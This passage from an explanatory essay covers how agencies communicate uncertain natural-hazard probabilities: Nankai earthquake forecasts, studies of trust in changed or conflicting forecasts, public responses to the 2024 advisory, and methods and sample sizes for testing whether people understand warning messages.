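More data could gradually narrow a single wide range, but if scientists found that one of two conflicting methods was wrong, the forecast would jump to the other method's range.

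Whether the conflict matters to a household depends on its action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose fixing furniture to the walls costs $200 and would prevent $5,000 of damage in a Nankai earthquake. The threshold is 4%, so the work is worthwhile under either method. Strengthening the house might cost $22,000 and prevent $40,000 of damage. That threshold is 55%, so the work is worthwhile only under the higher range, unless the household also counts its own safety or the damage from other earthquakes.

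A household that trusted both methods equally could average their results, but the committee did not say how much weight to give each method. It advised stressing the higher range as a precaution, not because it found that range more likely. A government dividing money between regions also needs the lower range, because only that range can be fairly compared with the figures for other ocean trenches.

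Psychologists use the term "conflict aversion" when people prefer sources that agree on a vague answer to sources that give definite but different answers. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn cite Smithson (1999) as evidence that people prefer messages to agree, all else being equal. They also describe studies by Budescu and colleagues in which people were less confident in their own decisions when financial advisers disagreed, but still used all the advice and made estimates close to a simple average of it.

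People may dislike conflicting estimates and still use them sensibly. None of this research tested two ranges of probabilities for a natural hazard, so we cannot tell from it whether residents would have coped better with "20–90% or more".

### Changing a forecast and getting it wrong

Forecasters sometimes keep an outdated forecast because they fear that changing it will make people trust them less. Burgeno and Joslyn describe a storm in Washington State in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic winds. By late Friday the chance of such winds was falling, but they did not immediately lower the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

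Burgeno and Joslyn compared how much trust falls when a forecast changes with how much it falls when a forecast is wrong. In their first experiment, 368 students, 363 of whom were included in the analysis, advised schools whether to close for snow. Each saw a Monday and a Tuesday forecast for Wednesday's snowfall. Students lost 2 points for advising closure, and 6 points for advising schools to stay open if at least six inches fell. On half of the main trials the forecast changed between the two days, and on half the Tuesday forecast was wrong by two inches. After learning how much snow had fallen, the students rated their trust from 1 to 6.

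In a related experiment, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn gave 349 students two simultaneous forecasts from different providers (*The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*). The forecasts agreed in half of the trials and differed by two inches in the other half.

| Kind of inconsistency | Trust when consistent and inconsistent | Trust when accurate and inaccurate |
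|---|---|---|
| One source changes its forecast | 3.21 and 3.07 | 3.35 and 2.93 |
| Two sources disagree | No significant difference | 3.51 and 2.40 |

In the first experiment, an incorrect forecast reduced trust three times as much as a changed forecast did. A change reduced trust significantly only when the final forecast was right. The comparison slightly favoured changes because they were smaller, averaging 1.5 inches, while the errors were 2 inches. Burgeno and Joslyn ran two further experiments with different sizes of change, and across all three, errors reduced trust more than changes did in most cases.

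Disagreement between providers even had some benefits. Students took both forecasts into account, expected a wider range of snowfall and made more cautious decisions. When the forecast they were rating turned out to be wrong, they trusted it slightly more if the other provider had disagreed with it, perhaps because the disagreement had prepared them for a surprise.

These results are a good reason to update a snow forecast promptly. They apply less well to the Nankai figures, because the students learned within seconds which forecast was right. Nobody can check a 30-year probability that way, so people may rely more on whether scientists agree with each other and with their own earlier statements. Conflicting instructions are more dangerous than conflicting estimates. Both papers cite a study in which conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina contributed to African American residents'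 failure to evacuate.

People may also misread a revision as a trend. Burgeno and Joslyn cite research in which people expected a forecast that had risen from 4 to 6 inches to keep rising. A fire agency that raises its forecast for a house from 20% to 30% may therefore lead residents to expect 40% tomorrow. A good forecast has no such predictable trend, because a forecaster who already expects to say 40% tomorrow should say 40% today. The Nankai figures did rise predictably from year to year, but only because the 30-year window kept moving.

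### A small probability that rose for a week

On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at the western edge of the Nankai zone. About two and a half hours later, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that a much larger earthquake had become more likely than usual. The government asked people to carry on with daily life but to check their preparations and stay especially alert for a week.

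Manabu Hashimoto, formerly of Kyoto University, put the chance of a Nankai earthquake in that week at around 0.5–0.6%. News reports at the time gave about 0.4%. How large an increase this is depends on the usual weekly chance. The weekly chances in the table come from different 30-year chances, assuming a constant risk over about 1,565 weeks.

| 30-year chance | Usual chance in a week | An advisory week at 0.5% is |
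|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10% | About 5 times as dangerous |
| 50% | 0.04% | About 11 times as dangerous |
| 20% | 0.01% | About 35 times as dangerous |

The relative risk is therefore uncertain, but the absolute risk rose by only about half a percentage point in every case. People could think an earthquake was probable if they heard "five times the usual danger", or ignore the advisory if they heard "a 99.5% chance that nothing will happen". At 0.5%, checking an emergency bag is worth the few minutes it takes, but cancelling a $1,000 trip is worthwhile only if it would avoid a loss of more than $200,000 in an earthquake, counting injury and death.

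Few people knew how small the chance of a major earthquake was in the week after a Nankai Trough advisory. Ohtani and Hayashi (大谷 and 林), in *2024 年 8 月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, asked 2,800 people in seven prefectures how likely it was in July 2023, and asked another 2,800 just after the August 2024 advisory ended.

| Believed chance | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 62% | 30% |
| 10% or 25% | 27% | 33% |
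| 1% or 0.1% (0.1% offered only in 2024) | 5% | 31% |
| No earthquake | 6% | 6% |

The improvement may be partly due to hindsight, since respondents in 2024 already knew that no earthquake had followed. Ohtani and Hayashi cite a University of Tokyo survey from the first days of the advisory, in which 30% of people in the affected region thought a large earthquake would happen and another 45% expected a smaller one, even though the authorities and the media were already reporting the low probability.

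Preparation changed less. Between Ohtani and Hayashi's surveys, the share of people with emergency drinking water rose from 53% to 65%, and the share with secured furniture from 33% to 37%. The deadly Noto earthquake of January 2024 may explain some of these increases. After the advisory, 27% checked their food or fuel and 25% did nothing.

The people who acted were mostly those who had already prepared, and a request to "recheck" preparations offers little to people who have made none. The University of Tokyo's Yasumoto (安本, 2026), in *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題*, surveyed 9,399 people three months after the advisory. In the region it covered, 35% of those who already stored water for disasters bought more, compared with 10% of those who had none. Only 3.5% of people with unsecured furniture secured any of it.

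The share of people who changed their travel plans depends heavily on which group is counted. In the University of Tokyo's August survey, only 2.1% of people in the affected prefectures said they had changed their travel or leisure plans. But of the 598 people in Yasumoto's survey who had a trip planned for that week, 36% changed or cancelled it. The rate was about the same for destinations inside and outside the region at risk. The government had not recommended cancelling any trips.

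Naoya Sekiya of the University of Tokyo blamed the ambiguous message, according to Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報*. Sekiya thought people had paid more attention to being told they could live normally than to the call for caution. More than 60% of the municipalities that answered a Cabinet Office survey had also been unsure how to respond, according to Jiji Press' *市町村「制度認知せず」12% 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024).

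One contributor to the Seismological Society's volume worries that people will stop acting once they know that a great earthquake follows only about one such advisory in 100. Ohtani and Hayashi's results give this worry some support. After the advisory, fewer people than in 2023 said they would take most of the suggested actions next time, whatever the stated probability. But an agency that relies on people overestimating the danger risks the "cry wolf" effect. Ohtani and Hayashi suggest replacing "megaquake attention" with a name that calls for stronger preparation, which would be honest at any probability.

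Yasumoto found that 28% of people who heard a similar advisory in the at-risk area of northern Japan in December 2025 checked their supplies, compared with 21% in the Nankai region in 2024. The first earthquake had shaken parts of the northern area violently, so the difference may not be due to the advisory's wording.

### Two versions of the 2025 announcement

The committee could have given the public a short message with one range:

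"The chance of a magnitude 8–9 earthquake along the Nankai Trough in the next 30 years is still high, at 60–90% or more. We have changed how we calculate it, but the danger is the same. Fix tall furniture to the wall and learn your route to high ground this week."

Or it could have explained the disagreement:

"The chance of a magnitude 8–9 earthquake along the Nankai Trough in the next 30 years is still high, but we cannot say exactly how high. One method uses the dates of past earthquakes and the movement of the ground, and gives 60–90% or more. Another uses only the dates and gives 20–50%. We do not know which is better. The figures have changed because we changed the calculation, not because the danger changed. Either way, you should fix tall furniture to the wall and learn your route to high ground this week."

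The first version is easier to remember and stays close to the familiar 80%, but it leaves out a disagreement that could affect expensive decisions, and residents may feel misled when they find the other range. The second version is more honest and lets people compare Nankai with other regions, but it takes longer to read, and some people will choose whichever range suits them.

| Part of the wording | Evidence |
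|---|---|
| "High" before any number | Weak. Half of those who had heard of the revision remembered this, but nobody tested a different order |
| Only the higher range | None that it leads to better decisions. The case for it is precaution and continuity |
| Both ranges | Indirect. Disagreement did not significantly reduce trust in the snow experiment and made people more cautious |
| The reason for the change | Indirect, from the studies that Kause and colleagues reviewed |
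| A specific action | Surveys show that people want this, but nobody has tested these sentences |

The second version is better for an official announcement. The committee had kept its lower estimate in the notes since 2013, but critics still found it and argued that the main figure was inflated. A local poster about furniture could leave out both ranges because the advice is the same under either.

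## Testing whether people have understood

An agency can compare two versions of an announcement before it publishes either. The Japanese committee, for example, could have shown each version of its Nankai message to a separate group of residents and asked both groups the same questions. The questions depend on the decision the message is meant to help people make, so a warning about leaving tonight needs different questions from a leaflet about replacing a roof.

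The agency then lists the likely misreadings. A questionnaire with fixed answers can count only the mistakes its writers thought of, so it helps to talk to people first. The Australian team that developed the fire prediction maps used both methods, according to Natural Hazards Research Australia (2025). They interviewed people who had been through bushfires, surveyed the public about existing maps, designed new maps with fire agencies, tested them in a second national survey and then held focus groups.

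The researchers held the focus groups in July and August 2024, about six months after the second survey, and only then heard participants mistake the red areas for ground that was already burning (Natural Hazards Research Australia, 2026). If they had held the groups first, they could have asked everyone who saw a prediction map in the survey where the fire was already burning, and learned how common the mistake was.

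### Four questions about one wildfire message

Suppose the message is "There is a 20% chance that the fire will reach your house by 8 p.m. on Saturday." Volunteers imagine that everyone in the household has already left and that a removal firm can still get to the house safely. They then answer four questions in this order:

1. The firm charges $300 to fetch your belongings. If you leave them and the fire reaches the house, you lose $6,000. You want to lose as little money as possible on average over many fires like this one. Do you hire the firm?
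2. If the forecast is right, what will have happened by 8 p.m. on Saturday? (The fire will have burned about a fifth of your neighbourhood; it will have reached your house; it will not have reached your house; it may or may not have reached your house.)
3. What is the chance that the fire will reach your house by noon on Saturday? (More than 20%; 20% or less; the message gives no clue.)
4. Without looking back, what chance did the message give?

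Volunteers make the decision first because the later questions contain hints. They answer the read-back question last and from memory, since they could otherwise copy the figure without thinking about it.

| Question | Best answer | Wrong answer | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Hire the firm, because $300 is less than the average loss of $1,200 | Do not hire it | Thinks 20% is too low to matter, or has not weighed the cost against the loss |
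| Deterministic construal error | The fire may or may not have reached the house | A fifth of the neighbourhood will have burned | Reads the chance as an area |
| | | The fire will have reached the house | Reads a warning as a certainty |
| | | The fire will not have reached the house | Reads a low chance as "no" |
| Inference | 20% or less | More than 20% | Thinks an earlier deadline means a higher chance |
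| | | The message gives no clue | Does not connect the chance with the time window |
| Read-back | 20% | 80% | Remembers the chance of escaping |
| | | Another number | Did not notice or remember the figure |

The agency can use the combination of answers to decide what to change. Volunteers who remember the 20% but think it means a fifth of the neighbourhood will burn need a clearer description of the event, and printing the number in larger type won't help them. Those who get everything right except the question about what to do understand the forecast but may need advice on how to act.

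A volunteer who always chooses the safe option would hire the firm without using the forecast. The agency can detect this by repeating the first question with a price of $1,500. The action threshold is then 25%, so the best answer is to leave the belongings where they are. People who hire the firm at both prices may just be cautious.

A cautious choice is weak evidence of careful reading. Eye tracking in *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* showed that people could pay limited visual attention to the graded maps that made them more cautious.

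To compare two versions of the message, the agency assigns each volunteer to one at random. If it showed one version in the city and the other in the country, differences between the residents could explain the result. It should also decide beforehand which question matters most, because with enough questions, one version will probably look better on at least one by chance.

### Which version people prefer

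Asking people which version is clearer is quicker than testing their understanding, but the answers can mislead. Lorenz, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Tailoring the visual communication of climate projections for local adaptation practitioners*, tested 99 British and 63 German local government staff who worked on climate or the environment. Each saw four graphs of projected summer temperatures and answered questions such as whether a change of −2.5°C or 5.0°C was more likely. They also said which graph was easiest to understand.

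The scatter plot and the pictograph contained the same information as each other, and so did the histogram and the bubble plot.

| Graph | Questions answered correctly, UK | Questions answered correctly, Germany | Called it easiest, UK | Called it easiest, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter plot | 88% | 70% | 21% | 35% |
| Pictograph | 49% | 62% | 6% | 3% |
| Histogram | 90% | 79% | 55% | 48% |
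| Bubble plot | 88% | 80% | 18% | 14% |

More than three times as many German participants called the histogram easiest as chose the bubble plot, but as a group they scored slightly higher on the bubble plot. The difference in scores was not significant, and everyone saw the bubble plot last, so practice may have helped. The safest conclusion is that they understood the histogram no better than the bubble plot. People who called a graph easiest also scored little or no better on it than everyone else (correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.17).

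People's preferences predicted which graphs they would use for planning or for persuading colleagues. Agencies therefore have some reason to ask what people prefer, since people may ignore a message they dislike. But Cheong and colleagues found that people chose safer flood routes with the less popular symbols, so the most popular option can lead to worse decisions.

Relying on people's own ratings of clarity could lead an agency to remove useful information. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of people from UK organisations with an interest in climate, in which 79% said that probability estimates hindered their understanding of maps and 46% said the same about graphs. An agency might delete the probabilities in response, even though many experiments have found that people make better decisions with them.

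### How many volunteers a test needs

Suppose 40% of people misread the current message, and the agency hopes a new version will reduce this to 30%. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the two shares. The number of people needed for each version is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

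The 7.85 comes from two common choices. The agency accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.842 on a bell curve, and the square of the sum of those two numbers is 7.85.

Here the bracket is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.45. Dividing by 0.1<sup>2</sup> gives 45, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 354 people for each version, or 708 in total.

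| Fall in misreading | People needed for each version |
|---|---|
| From 40% to 20% | 79 |
| From 40% to 30% | 354 |
| From 40% to 35% | About 1,470 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. About 70–80 people saw each map in the Australian survey, so comparing two single maps would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%. The researchers mostly compared groups of maps that shared a colour or a border, which gave them larger samples.

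Careless answers further raise the number of people needed. If a fifth of the volunteers choose one of four options at random, the same improvement will look like a fall from 37% to 29%, and the agency will need about 540 people for each version.

It takes far fewer people to discover a misreading than to measure how common it is. If 40% of the public make a mistake, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen people will make it is 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 92%. So an agency with only an afternoon to spare can still find common misreadings by asking a few residents to explain a draft in their own words.

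### What a test result leaves uncertain

Online volunteers may differ from the people who will receive the warning. Dootson and Kuligowski report that around 13% of respondents in the Australian survey had a state emergency service member in their household, and such people may know more about fires than most. An online panel also excludes residents who rarely use the internet, some of whom may need the most help to leave.

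An average score can be misleading, because a new wording could raise it by helping numerate readers while confusing others. Kause and colleagues found that people with better numerical skills understood uncertain climate findings better. To check for this problem, the agency has to recruit enough people with weaker numerical skills. If they make up a quarter of the volunteers, it needs about 1,400 volunteers per version to get 354 of them in each group.

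Results may not carry over to another language or country. The British staff in the climate study scored 39 percentage points lower on the pictograph than on the scatter plot, but the Germans' scores on the two did not differ significantly. Both groups saw the same graphs, with questions that Lorenz had translated. Colours can also mean different things. Cheong and colleagues note that red commonly suggests danger in Western countries but is traditionally associated with happiness and prosperity in East Asia. An agency should therefore test a translated warning separately with people who will rely on it.

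Volunteers in a test usually have time to think, while residents may read a warning as they pack. Differences between wildfire maps hardly mattered when there was no time limit but became important when there was one, so the agency should test an urgent warning with and without a time limit. Small payments for good decisions encourage volunteers to read carefully, but a test cannot reproduce the fear of losing a home or the difficulty of moving a sick relative.

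People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. Members of the Australian focus groups agreed that they would leave if their house were in a red area, but some residents in real bushfires left only after seeing heavy smoke or embers. Even someone who understands the warning and intends to leave may have no car, or may wait for the rest of the family.

This gap can shrink the benefit of a better message. Suppose a new version raises the share of people who intend to leave from 60% to 70%. If half of those who intend to leave do so, and a tenth of the others do too, the share who leave rises only from 34% to 38%. Detecting that difference would take about 2,260 people for each version, more than six times as many as the test of misreading needs.

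### Checking what people did

After a fire, the agency should survey residents within days, before they forget what they knew at each point. It can ask whether they saw the message, what they did and when, and only then what they thought the forecast meant. The sample should include people who never saw the message, because clearer wording would not have helped them. The agency can check people's memories against traffic counts and shelter records.

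A survey of residents cannot easily show that a warning message caused people to act. Residents who read the message may already have been more worried, or closer to the fire, than those who did not. Randomly assigning messages to households would solve this problem, but it is hard to justify giving some households a warning that may be worse, and neighbours would compare messages.

Agencies can experiment more freely before the fire season. In the Colorado study that sent property ratings to households, researchers varied the letters at random and counted visits to a website. A fire agency could do the same, then inspect the properties a few months later to see whether owners had cleared vegetation.

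### How two reviews choose and grade their evidence

Agencies don't have time to test every choice of wording, so they also have to rely on reviews of other people's experiments. One is a "living" systematic review by Ripberger and colleagues, who planned to update it as new studies appeared. They described their methods in a 2020 report and published the review in a journal in 2022 as *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*.

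They began by searching three databases for studies of how probability information affects protective decisions, intentions and behaviour. This produced 725 different studies, of which 29 met their criteria. Twelve earlier reviews supplied 37 more. Most of the final 327 studies came from the references in these 66 and from later work that cited them. The criteria excluded many qualitative studies, and would often exclude focus groups like the Australian ones.

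Two researchers independently scored each study from 1 to 3 on three questions: whether its results apply to the public, whether it shows cause and effect, and how closely its subject relates to weather hazards. Studies of whether people understand and use probabilities scored highest. Many studies examined verbal probabilities, but they generally scored low. Experiments on numerical formats were better at showing cause and effect, but their participants rarely represented the US population.

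Craig and colleagues instead reviewed 17 reviews on improving people's understanding of risk, 12 of which dealt with health. Two researchers screened the abstracts separately, and their agreement scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement in Kause and colleagues' review was 0.89. Craig and colleagues grouped the findings by theme and described them, because the studies differed too much to combine the results statistically.

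A review of reviews covers a lot of research but is further from the original experiments. Craig and colleagues list Ripberger's review as covering 29 studies, which matches the number left after the database search alone. They acknowledge that they could not examine the methods and participants of all the underlying studies in detail.

| Recommendation | Ripberger and colleagues | Craig and colleagues |
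|---|---|---|
| Give probabilities instead of a point forecast | Well supported, with very consistent results | Supported, if the explanation is clear |
| Put a number beside a verbal probability | Well supported | Supported, since people understand numbers better than words |
| Choose frequencies over percentages | Not supported, with no consistent advantage for either | No general preference, but frequencies should share a denominator |
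| Use icon arrays | Useful for teaching, but perhaps not just before an emergency | Supported, mainly by health research |
| Use bar charts | Advise against them | Generally helpful |
| Stress the good or the bad outcome | Weak, with no choice that is always best | Weak, with no agreement on the direction of the effect |

Neither team formally graded its recommendations, so the ratings in the table summarise what each team wrote. Ripberger and colleagues describe turning findings into advice as the "most difficult and subjective step" of their work.

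The disagreement over bar charts may exist because the charts showed different things. *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, one of the studies that Ripberger and colleagues cite against bar charts, covers charts that show an average and its error. The health reviews mostly cover charts that show the size of a risk. A bar showing a 20% chance of fire is more like the health charts, but an agency would still have to test whether people understand it.

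The two teams also give different advice on frequencies. Ripberger and colleagues prefer "1 in 5" to "20 in 100", whereas Craig and colleagues recommend using the same denominator throughout, because "1 in 10" and "2 in 10" are easier to compare than "1 in 10" and "1 in 5". This difference matters only when a message contains more than one risk. Percentages avoid the problem because they are always out of 100.

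Ripberger and colleagues want more research on how people combine probability with severity when an event is unlikely but very harmful. The evidence on this is among the weakest they reviewed, although many households near a wildfire face this kind of risk.
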